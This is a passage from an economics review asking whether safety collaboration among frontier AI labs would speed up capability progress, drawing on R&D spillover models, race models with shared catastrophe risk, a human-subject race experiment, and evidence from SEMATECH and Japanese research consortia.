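López and Vives (2016), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, found a similar pattern in a model of firms that give some weight to each other's profits because they share investors. Greater common ownership increases research when spillovers are high and decreases it when they are low, and the spillovers required for an increase are generally higher in more concentrated markets. Since there are only a few leading AI labs, this counts against the idea that shared investors would speed up their research.

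### Safety research with a capability by-product

All these models include only one kind of research, which always improves the product. Labs that collaborate on safety would cooperate on one kind of research and compete on another. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* comes closer to this because its firms run joint and separate research at the same time. In this model, the information that partners share also helps their separate research, and the two kinds reinforce each other. Joint research makes up between 20 and 80 percent of the total, and its share is larger when spillovers are higher. But both kinds serve the same commercial purpose, so the model has no equivalent of a safety method that does nothing for capabilities.

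The d'Aspremont and Jacquemin equations can be extended to include a capability externality from safety research. The values used here are invented for illustration. Each lab does s units of safety research, and a fraction e of each unit also improves capability in the same way as ordinary research. The externality is absent when e is 0, and when e is 1 a unit of safety research improves capability as much as a unit of capability research. Safety results spill over at their own rate, β_s, which the labs can raise by agreement, while capability research continues to spill over at β = 0.2.

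Each lab's capability gain from safety work, its own and its rival's, is then

E = e(1 + β_s)s.

This gain lowers a lab's costs before the lab sets its capability budget, so it has the same effect as a larger a − A. A lab with lower costs sells more and therefore profits more from each further improvement, which leads it to do more capability research. With separate budgets, total progress is 3.16 + 1.32E, so each unit of by-product leads to roughly a third of a unit of extra capability research.

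In this example, each lab does 2 units of safety research, and an agreement raises β_s from 0.2 to 1. The table shows each lab's capability progress before the agreement. The last three columns show its progress after the agreement, depending on who sets the capability budget.

| e | Before | Each lab | An outside cap at the old level | Both labs jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1.90 |
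| 0.25 | 3.95 | 4.47 | 4.35 | 3.10 |
| 0.5 | 4.74 | 5.79 | 5.54 | 4.29 |

If safety research has no by-product, sharing it doesn't change the pace of capability progress. When each lab sets its own budget, sharing speeds up capability progress by 13 percent at e = 0.25 and by 22 percent at e = 0.5. A cap on capability research removes less than half of this increase, because most of the increase comes from the safety research itself.

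The last column shows the opposite effect. If the labs also set their capability research budgets jointly, progress falls, because at β = 0.2 each lab's capability research mostly takes business from the other. The by-product outweighs this only if e is above about 0.78. But the result depends on how much capability research spills over. If β were 0.8, the 3.10 in the middle row would become 7.19 under joint budgets. Joint budgeting could therefore slow progress if the labs guard their methods well, but speed it up if their methods already leak.

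Safety collaboration might also increase the leakage. Suppose engineers who meet to discuss safety reveal enough about training to raise β from 0.2 to 0.5. With separate budgets and no by-product, progress rises only from 3.16 to 3.33. If spillovers are in spending, progress falls from 2.50 to 2.00. Leakage between equally advanced labs does little on its own to advance the frontier in either version.

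The example has so far assumed that each lab keeps doing 2 units of safety research, but the labs could free-ride here too. Before the agreement, each lab had 2.4 units of safety knowledge, 2 from its own research and 0.4 from its rival's. With full sharing, each can have the same 2.4 units if both do only 1.2 units of research. If both cut back that far, the by-product and the level of safety stay the same, and any deeper cut reduces both. By this route, sharing speeds up capabilities only to the extent that it increases what the labs know about safety, and e sets the ratio between the two.

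Effort saved on safety can speed up capabilities even when labs learn nothing new about safety. This does not happen in the basic model, because each lab already does as much capability research as it finds profitable. It can happen when labs are short of chips or skilled staff. If a shortage limits each lab to 1.5 units of capability research, and the 0.8 units of effort it saves on safety produce 0.8 units of capability research instead, progress rises from 1.80 to 2.76 even though e is 0.

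That one-for-one exchange is probably too favourable. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes in his calibration that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of compute, so doubling the chips makes research only 41 percent faster. Gan also finds that a regulator who must fix a lab's compute shares before knowing how safety research works loses little, unless safety work also advances capability. Uncertainty about e would be a serious problem for a safety agreement for much the same reason, since nobody could say in advance how much the agreement would advance capability.

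Some institutions would pool safety budgets and leave capability budgets alone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* argues that labs probably do too little exploratory safety research, because it has high upfront costs and others share the benefits. If the law required labs to insure themselves through a mutual insurer they owned, they would in effect have to join a safety research venture. This would deal with the free-riding, but it would also increase the capability progress that safety research produces as a by-product. In the example with e = 0.25, a venture that raised safety research from 2 to 3 units per lab, with everything shared, would bring capability progress to 5.13, compared with 4.47 with sharing alone.

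### How well the models fit AI labs

Economists built these models to find ways to increase research. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's example, the socially best amount of research is higher than firms choose under any of the arrangements, so an agreement that increases research brings them closer to it. But the example assumes that research poses no danger. If capability research carries a risk of catastrophe that the labs do not fully bear, the best amount could be lower than what they already do, and the arguments for joint budgets would then become arguments against them, and vice versa. The calculations of how much research each firm does would still hold only if the labs themselves ignored the risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* drops that assumption and lets two firms adjust their speed continuously under a shared risk of disaster.

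The model also has no prize for arriving first. In it, a firm with slightly lower costs earns slightly more, whereas a lab that builds a decisive system months before its rivals might take most of the market. Hinloopen notes that when only the first successful innovator will profit, firms may decide collectively not to enter the race. Joint budgets could then slow research even if β were well above one half. Strong competition for customers also discourages joint research, because buyers then receive the gains and the partners have little reason to pay for it. Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, likewise found that industry-wide agreements to share costs and results tend to benefit society when competition in the product market is low, but competition among the frontier labs is not low.

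The models also leave out time. Each firm chooses its research once, and its costs fall in a single step, so the models cannot distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting rise in the rate of progress. They also assume that the two firms start out identical, so they cannot show a difference between how fast the leader advances and how fast a follower catches up. In reality, a leading lab gives away more than it receives and may refuse terms that two equals would accept.

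Dakhlia and colleagues report an objection by Salant and Shaffer (1998), who dropped the requirement that identical partners do the same amount of research and found that joint ventures can then outperform separate research at low spillovers as well. The objection does not affect the worked example, where an equal split is the most profitable at any positive β. If research cost half as much, however, the partners would earn more at β = 0.2 by concentrating it in one firm. A safety venture between unequal labs could also end up with one lab as the main researcher and the other as its customer.

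Finally, the spillover is free and arrives at a constant rate. In practice, firms need some absorptive capacity to use what they learn, and in AI they may also have to buy the knowledge from a rival. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, modelled a company that trains its model on answers from a leader's better model. The company pays the leader's normal price for each token (a word or piece of a word), and its quality after buying n tokens is q_max − k/n^t, where t is between 0 and 1 and q_max is below the leader's quality. If t is one half, the company must buy four times as many tokens to halve the gap between its quality and q_max.

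In this setting, the rival chooses the spillover rate. When the leader's price is low, raising it makes the rival copy more, because the rival has to compete on quality. Above a certain price, raising it further makes the rival copy less and compete on price instead. By assumption, copying alone never takes the rival past the leader, so it speeds up catch-up, but advancing the frontier requires original research. Safety collaboration that gives a rival generous access to a model would therefore mainly help the rival catch up faster, unless the rival combined what it learned with its own discoveries.

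These gaps make the numbers useless as forecasts, but the distinction between results and budgets does not depend on the numbers. Frontier labs share some safety information but keep separate budgets, and the models disagree most about this arrangement. It lowers progress by a tenth in one cost model and by half in the other, but raises it by two thirds in the quality model. The models agree more closely that collaboration would greatly speed up capabilities only if the labs shared results that improve capabilities and jointly funded that research, or used the effort they save on safety to relieve a shortage in capability research.

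## Models of a race with shared danger

The models of research cooperation included no danger, so safety did not affect how fast a firm wanted to go. Race models add a disaster that would harm every competitor and, usually, a prize for finishing first. A lab then weighs its chance of winning against the danger its speed creates. If its technology becomes safer, it may choose to go faster, even when the safety research contains nothing capability researchers could use.

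### Knowing where rivals stand

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can skimp on safety to finish sooner. A team's score is its skill minus its safety precautions, and the highest score wins. Precautions run from 0, where the winner is certain to cause a disaster, to 1, where it certainly won't. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

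Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the follower can win only by cutting its own to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore lets the leader win if s is at most Δ/e, and the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is higher. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's precautions are 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the follower narrows the gap to 0.1, the chance rises to 83 percent. Collaboration that mainly helps a trailing lab catch up would be dangerous in this model.

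Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows how much safety to give up to stay ahead, while a team without that information might give up safety for nothing. But labs that test each other's models and find a wide gap have less reason to cut corners than labs that find they are level.

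### When a safer technology raises the danger

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rival states, examines what happens when a dangerous technology becomes safer for everyone. In its model, two states advance through three levels of technical knowledge. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge, deployment carries no risk.

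Suppose two states are level at the middle stage, with the values from one of the draft's charts, in which losing the race is 30 percent as bad as a disaster. The weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries it. If the most powerful version has a 22 percent chance, their equations imply that both states settle for the weaker one and that the race ends in disaster 9 percent of the time.

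Now suppose that shared safety research lowers the most powerful version's risk from 22 percent to 18. That version is now safe enough to be worth the gamble, so both states deploy it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to 19 percent. The states switch to it when its risk falls to about 21 percent. Further safety research reduces the danger, but the race becomes safer than it was at the start only once the most powerful version's risk falls below about 8 percent.

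Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, a form of offsetting response. They distinguish it from moral hazard because the states take more risk in response to safer technology, rather than because someone else will bear the harm. When enmity is high, states may already be deploying the most powerful version they have, so they can't respond to safety research by deploying a more powerful one, and the research makes the race safer. Because of risk compensation, the draft suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until these are good enough to reduce the danger substantially.

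This offsetting response affects only deployment because, in the model, knowledge grows at a fixed rate whatever the states do. If AI labs responded the same way, they would release more powerful models earlier. Their research would speed up only if they spent the resulting revenue on it.

According to the draft, close races are not always the most dangerous. When enmity is high and the weaker technology works fairly well, a state that is behind gambles on the technology it has, and catching up makes it more careful. When enmity is lower, the state waits until it catches up, and then the danger rises. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that uses this kind of inequality. The leader shares some discoveries, and in exchange the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

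### How fast a racing lab chooses to go

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models companies that choose how fast to do research. It covers a takeoff period that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share x of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it spends more months exposed to the danger of the models it already has.

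Lab n chooses its share to maximise

U_n = exp[−(H(x_1) + … + H(x_N))/N] · exp[−rT(x_n)] · (Πp_n + B).

The first factor is the probability that none of the N labs causes a catastrophe, where H is the cumulative hazard, or the monthly danger summed over the period. The second factor discounts later arrival, where T is the number of months to the end of the period and r is the monthly discount rate. In the third factor, B is the value of a surviving lab, Π is an extra commercial prize for one lab, and p_n is lab n's chance of winning it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures the commercial advantage of arriving early.

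Let V be the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove if all the labs slowed down together. If one lab arrives a month sooner, it adds only V/N to the hazard, because the other labs haven't changed their speed. It gains r from the earlier arrival and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything at stake. The lab stops speeding up when the added hazard equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives

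V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A lab accepts another month of delay only if V is at least this high. The term Nr arises because each lab counts only its own share of the danger, and the other term arises because each lab hopes to take customers from its rivals. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, the labs all arrive together, so none can win the prize by being faster, and they count the whole danger. Their hurdle is then just r, or 0.25 percent a month. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as one under a common rule.

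In the baseline, three racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut that research to 0.06 percent of compute, lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. The labs would still finish because compute doubles every six months. If only one lab cut its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57 percent.

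### Giving back part of the safety gain

Better safety research lowers the remaining hazard, so another month of delay removes less of it. V then falls below the hurdle, and each lab moves compute from serving customers to capability research until V rises back to the hurdle or no compute is left for customers.

Gan tested this in two ways, by imposing a higher safety share on every lab and by raising the safety yield, which is how much knowledge a month of safety research produces. The table compares the labs' response with what would have happened if they had kept research at 50 percent. Gan's equations also give the takeoff periods and, for the two higher safety shares, the risk if research had stayed unchanged.

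| Change for all labs | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Risk after the response | Safety gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 75% | – |
| Safety share of 10% | 59% | 17.1 months | 65% | 67.5% | 25% |
| Safety share of 25% | 75% (ceiling) | 15.8 months | 46% | 53.6% | 26% |
| Safety yield × 1.25 | 61% | 16.9 months | 63% | 66% | 26% |
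| Safety yield × 1.5 | 78% | 15.6 months | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Safety yield × 2 | 95% (ceiling) | 14.6 months | 32% | 44% | 29% |

In every row, the labs go faster but the danger still falls, unlike in the two-state example. The speedup is also fairly small. Making research twice as productive for safety shortens the takeoff period by 3.4 months, or 19 percent, partly because the pace of capability research rises only with the square root of its compute.

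The response is probably too strong, because labs in this model earn nothing from serving customers. A real lab that took all its chips away from paying customers would soon run short of money.

Labs can also speed up when safety research becomes less productive. When Gan lowered the safety yield to three quarters of its baseline value, research jumped to 95 percent of compute and the risk rose to 89 percent. Waiting then produced too little safety to be worthwhile. Labs in this model hold back most when safety research works well enough to make waiting worthwhile but leaves considerable danger that more waiting could remove.

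Requiring labs to put 25 percent of their compute into safety speeds up research when there are three labs but slows it down when there are four, because the four have no spare compute. With four labs, the reward for beating rivals is large enough that each already puts 95 percent of its compute into research and finishes in 14.6 months. The requirement would leave at most 75 percent for research and lengthen the period to 15.8 months.

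### Publishing capability findings

In this model, sharing capability findings has the opposite effect from sharing safety research if the labs share every finding. When they all publish each finding immediately, they work from the same frontier and arrive together. No lab can improve its odds of winning, so the labs no longer have a reason to rush for the prize. Each lab's research also advances the whole industry and adds to the danger in the same proportion, so a lab weighs the full hazard against the full benefit of arriving sooner. The hurdle falls to r, and the labs choose the same 69-month pace as under a common rule. The result resembles the free-riding in models without danger.

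Gan names three ways in which real publication falls short of this:

- Labs may publish a finding late and stay ahead until they do, so speed again improves their odds of winning the prize.
- Labs keep some research private, and private research gives them a reason to speed up.
- Foreign rivals can read published findings too, and the model leaves them out.

Gan also averages the labs' research instead of adding it up, so publication never makes research more productive. If three labs' research compute instead counted as a single pool, with no duplication, and the labs kept research at 50 percent, Gan's equations would give a takeoff period of about 12.5 months instead of 18. Labs that shared enough to help each other, but kept enough private to go on racing, could therefore progress faster than labs that shared nothing.

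### The White House Accord

The Accord's four layers of controls and audits let each lab choose its research share. Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent a month. Making the four layers legally binding would still not limit the labs' speed.

The audits could reduce danger by making labs do more or better safety research, and the table above shows roughly by how much. Even if they raised every lab's safety share to 25 percent, which the Accord does not ask for, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the same safety share under a common rule. The labs would also finish about two months sooner. The model does not include auditing itself, so these numbers leave out any delay that a serious finding might cause.

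### Keeping pace with safety

In Gan's model, labs choose one research share and keep it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can occur only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

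The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing (advancing together exactly as fast as safety does), because the extra profit from going faster outweighs the danger even if both do it. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Between the cutoffs, either outcome is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

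Faster safety progress raises g, which lowers both cutoffs and favours pacing. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is above the threshold. If g is 0.5, the hazard lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so the firms might race or pace. If better safety research raises g to 0.6, the upper cutoff falls to 0.8, below the hazard, and permanent racing is no longer a possible outcome. Firms that had been racing would slow from full speed to 0.6, while firms that had been pacing would speed up from 0.5 to 0.6, since the rate of safety progress was the only limit on their speed.

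The result differs from Gan's because the two models assume different kinds of danger. Gan's labs face some danger at any speed, and better safety research reduces what they gain by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is a completely safe speed, and better safety research brings it closer to full speed, so labs give up less by holding back. Neither model determines how much collaboration would add to safety research, and Fudenberg and Koh's takes g as given.

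Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms see each other's progress only when models are released, a firm can race in private and build a lead of L(1 − g), where L is the delay before its rival notices. With g at 0.5 and a six-month delay, the secret lead equals three months of full-speed work. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten it. Armstrong and colleagues found that information raised the danger, but the teams in their model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to a rival's later move.

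*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. The danger comes from building the technology and ends when the firms stop building. Restraint depends on each firm seeing immediately that the other has stopped, and on each believing that the other is rational. When that belief is strong, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

### More racers and more resources

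Collaboration that helps trailing labs catch up could add contenders at the frontier. In Gan's model, as the number of labs goes from two to three to four, the racing hurdle rises from 5.0 to 8.3 to 10.6 percent a month, and the takeoff period shortens from 27.7 to 18 to 14.6 months. Gan calculates these figures assuming that, at any common research share, the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional frontier lab adds its own hazard, labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

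Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. But in Polborn's (2025) model, the danger arises only when there are at least two competitors, and each additional one makes the players less reckless. The effect of adding a competitor therefore depends on how a model represents the prize and the danger.

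In the 2026 paper's model, giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks). Whether it also raises the danger depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety as well, as Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026). Labs that save chips and staff time by pooling safety tests have, in effect, more resources, so the model implies faster progress unless the labs must put the savings into safety work.

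In a crowded market, firms race even when they expect to lose from racing, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can gain by credibly committing to slow down, because its rivals then slow down too. In Gan's baseline, rivals do not respond to a very small change by one lab, and their response becomes noticeable only when that lab slows down considerably.

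### An experiment with human players

Evidence on how people behave in such a race is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

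A setback wiped out the earnings of a player who had won or tied. The chance of a setback grew with the fraction of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The planned comparison of the 60 and 90 percent groups found practically no difference in players' choices (an effect size of −0.03 standard deviations). Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

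The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The regression estimates suggest that players with less to fear chose Unsafe more often, consistent with an offsetting response, although one figure caption gives the opposite result. For choices made after players had seen each other's first moves, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

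Opponents' choices mattered more. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was significant in only some versions of the analysis. After a player's own Unsafe choice, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices.

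These patterns come from exploratory analyses, and the researchers caution against reading them as cause and effect. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test a shared danger. The results still suggest that people watch a rival's conduct more closely than the size of the risk. If so, visible restraint by one lab would be more useful than Gan's baseline implies.

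### Which results depend on the assumptions

The 18-month race is an input to Gan's model. Gan took that figure and the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, and then set κ so that they would choose that share. The model produces the figure of 69 months under a common rule, which changes fairly little with the inputs. Raising the full-speed takeoff period from 9 to 36 months raises the coordinated one from 63 to 84. Lowering the full-speed risk to 25 percent reduces the racing hurdle to 1.7 percent a month, which is still 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule.

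The common rule has an advantage only if safety research works. If waiting produced no safety knowledge, it would just prolong exposure to dangerous models, and neither racing labs nor coordinated ones would slow down.

The share of the danger that comes from competition for the prize is less certain. Removing that competition first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it when each lab already bears the full hazard of its own research closes only 39 percent. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent.

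The size of the offsetting response is the least settled. Gan calculated the 26 to 34 percent figure only for the baseline hazard and prize, and a lower safety yield makes labs speed up for a different reason. Stafford and colleagues found that safety improvements could backfire across a wide range of parameter values, including with more than two racers, but only where the rivals had been holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which nobody holds back. The catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy. Its size therefore does not deter them, and making the technology safer would not speed up the race.

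Shared safety research speeds up capabilities through the offsetting response only if danger had been slowing the labs down and they can still choose their own speed.

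## Studies of research consortia and opened patents

In the economic models, the effect of shared research depends on how much rivals' findings overlap, how much already leaks between them and what they do with the effort they save. Economists have studied these questions in other industries, where firms pooled their research or had to open it to others. The economists could rarely measure technical progress directly, so they tracked research spending, patents, citations between patents and market shares.

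### SEMATECH

In 1987 fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH, a joint venture to improve chip manufacturing. They had been losing customers to Japanese producers. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips. It resembled a shared programme of safety tests in that every member needed the work and none sold it. Members paid 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, and lent the venture more than half of its 400 technical staff. The US Department of Defense paid just under half of the yearly budget of about $200 million.

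In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) tested two hypotheses about how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending. If the venture committed members to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, their total spending should have risen by up to 1 percent of sales. If it removed duplicated work, their spending should have fallen. They compared members with non-members, using the accounts of 71 American chip firms, including six SEMATECH members, from 1970 to 1993. They controlled for each firm's usual research intensity, its spending the year before, its age and industry-wide swings.

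Members' research spending as a share of sales fell by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points relative to non-members. In 1991 the drop was about $300 million, or 9 percent of the industry's research. The estimate includes members' payments to SEMATECH. Since no firm had to pay more than $15 million, the six firms' separate research may have fallen by as much as $390 million, nearly twice the venture's whole budget. Part of this saving came from the public subsidy, which paid for research that members would otherwise have funded themselves.

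The saved-effort route depends on what firms do with the saving. These firms did not put all of it back into research, since their total research spending fell. Their profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales relative to non-members, far more than the saving can explain, so something else must have helped them too.

Nobody knows whether SEMATECH members' technology advanced faster because of the consortium. Intel believed that SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production. But Irwin and Klenow's estimates of the effect on yearly productivity growth ranged from −0.4 to +5.8 percentage points, with standard errors of about 4 or 5 points, so they are compatible with a large gain, no gain or a loss.

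The spending estimate also has weaknesses. Firms chose whether to join, and the comparison cannot distinguish a cut by members from an increase by non-members. In the raw figures, members' research rose slightly after SEMATECH began, from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales, while non-members' research rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* called the effect small and only marginally significant. That seems to understate its statistical significance, since the four main estimates lie between 2.6 and 3.8 standard errors from zero. Of the five members that replied to Irwin and Klenow's questions, two said that SEMATECH had let them spend less, and three said that their contributions had come out of an unchanged research budget.

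Frontier labs might use savings differently from chip makers. The chip makers saved money, which a company can hand to its shareholders. A lab that shares safety tests also saves researchers' time and computing power, and it has more reason to reuse these when they are scarce, though it could still use the computing power to serve paying customers. SEMATECH is therefore decent evidence that rivals can save effort by pooling work they would all have done anyway, but it is not evidence that saved effort leads to faster progress.

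### Which Japanese consortia worked

By contrast, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) found in *Japanese Research Consortia* that Japanese firms that often took part in government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and had more productive research, partly because more knowledge passed between members.

The type of work may explain the difference. SEMATECH bought and tested manufacturing equipment that members would otherwise have tested separately. In Japan, firms that saw commercial promise in a consortium's technology often ran their own programme alongside the joint one so that they could bring the technology to market once the consortium ended. If frontier labs behave like this, a shared safety test would reduce the work each lab does, while a shared method with a large capability externality would lead each lab to do more capability research.

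Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* compares about 145 consortia that started between 1980 and 1992. For each one, officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified the patent classes closest to its goals. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the joint work, and compared the counts with those of similar research-intensive firms that had not joined. They also counted patents granted in the United States, because a Japanese firm would translate and refile an application only for its more promising ideas.

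In Branstetter and Sakakibara's simpler comparison, members led by about 60 percent in the year a consortium began. Joint research is unlikely to have produced such a large lead so soon, which suggests that the firms that joined were already on the rise. When the two researchers controlled for lasting differences between firms and between consortia, the gain shrank to about 5 percent, though it persisted over time.

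Members also seem to have held discoveries back. Under government rules, many consortia owned the patents that came directly from their research. Members' lead over other firms faded four to eight years after the consortia started, when half of them were ending, and then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms waited to file until they could keep the patents for themselves. An AI lab in a safety venture could likewise keep quiet about commercially valuable findings and share only the less valuable ones.

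### Closeness in technology and in the market

The consortia differed a great deal, which let Branstetter and Sakakibara ask what the better ones had in common. To measure how close two firms were in technology, they listed each firm's patents by field and calculated

T = F₁·F₂ / √[(F₁·F₁)(F₂·F₂)],

where F₁ and F₂ are the two lists and the dot means multiplying them field by field and adding up. Suppose one firm has 30 patents in speech recognition and 40 in displays, and another has 40 and 30. T is then 2,400/2,500, or 0.96. Two firms with no field in common score 0. The average consortium scored 0.47.

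They measured product-market closeness as the share of a firm's markets in which it competed with another member, using data on 591 narrowly defined markets. The average was only 0.17, because the government had often brought together firms that were not direct rivals.

Consortia whose members were close in technology did better. One of the main comparisons uses US patents and looks at the same firm in different consortia. Its estimates imply that a consortium one standard deviation above average in technological closeness raised members' patenting by about 14 percent, while one standard deviation more closeness in the product market lowered it by about 8 percent. The product-market result fits the models in which strong competition for customers discourages joint research.

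The technology result is the more reliable of the two. It held in the strictest test, which also allowed for unmeasured differences between consortia. In that test, the estimate for product rivalry was still negative but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. In a smaller sample it was positive, but again not distinguishable from zero.

Frontier labs are close on both measures, so the two effects work in opposite directions. Suppose a group of labs scored 0.95 in technology and 0.77 in the product market, near the highest values among the Japanese consortia. The estimates from the main comparison would put this group only 2 percent above the average consortium, while those from the strictest test would put it about 27 percent above. Few consortia in the data probably had this combination of scores, so both figures are extrapolations, but they give no reason to think that rivalry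 alone would make a venture between labs fail.

The measure of product rivalry also depends on which firm it is calculated for. Google competes with Anthropic in most of what Anthropic sells, but Google also sells advertising and phones, so the measure is very high for Anthropic and lower for Google. Google should therefore have less to lose than Anthropic from joint research between them.

A high T means that firms have similar expertise, but not necessarily complementary knowledge. Firms with similar expertise understand each other's results, as the idea of absorptive capacity implies, but they are also more likely to make the same discovery twice. Patent counts may hide some of this duplication, since two firms can each patent their own version of an idea. Branstetter and Sakakibara acknowledge that their measure can also miss useful combinations of distant technologies. For frontier labs,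 the most productive exchange would probably be between teams with the same skills and different results, such as one studying how a model reasons internally and another studying how to supervise models more capable than their overseers.

### Basic and applied research

Consortia that did more basic research had better results than those that did more applied research. Branstetter and Sakakibara used a survey in which Japanese research managers rated their projects on a five-point scale from basic to highly applied. Members of a consortium one standard deviation more basic than average had patenting gains that were larger by roughly a third or more. Competition may again explain this, because basic research is further from any product, so even firms that sell similar things can share it without immediately helping a rival win their customers.

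This estimate covers only about 53 consortia, and basic projects may have differed in some other way, such as having better researchers. Neither the degree of management control nor the size of a consortium's budget made a clear difference. The measure of spending is poor, though, because Branstetter and Sakakibara could not see what firms spent on their parallel programmes.

Safety research ranges from basic to applied. A study of why models learn to deceive is basic, while a collection of jailbreak prompts or a filter for dangerous requests is applied. The Frontier Model Forum's exchanges have so far been mostly applied. If the Japanese pattern held for AI, joint research on how models learn and reason would produce more progress than these exchanges, some of it in capabilities.

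But the pattern took a long time to appear. Branstetter and Sakakibara counted patents for up to 15 years after a consortium started. In Gan's baseline, the whole race takes 18 months. Basic research that takes a decade to produce results would come too late to affect it, unless AI agents shortened the delay as well.

### Knowledge gained and business lost

Companies also learn from each other without joining a consortium. To measure how much, Bloom and colleagues used data on American companies from 1980 to 2001 and compared them by both technology and product market. Companies close in one are often far apart in the other. For example, a drug maker and a pesticide maker may use the same chemistry but share no customers. If the drug maker does better when the pesticide maker does more research, knowledge has probably spilled over. Two sellers of headache remedies may share customers but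 use different chemistry. If one loses value when the other does more research, the other has probably taken some of its business.

A company and its neighbours may also increase their research at the same time because their whole field has become more promising. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some companies for reasons unrelated to its promise. They found both effects, but the knowledge effect was much larger. The total return to research, counting what other companies gained and lost, was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it. Smaller companies' research benefited others less because they tended to work in technological niches.

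The result suggests that a large lab working on the same problems as everyone else gives away much of its research even without an agreement. β₀ would then be high, and a safety agreement would have less to add.

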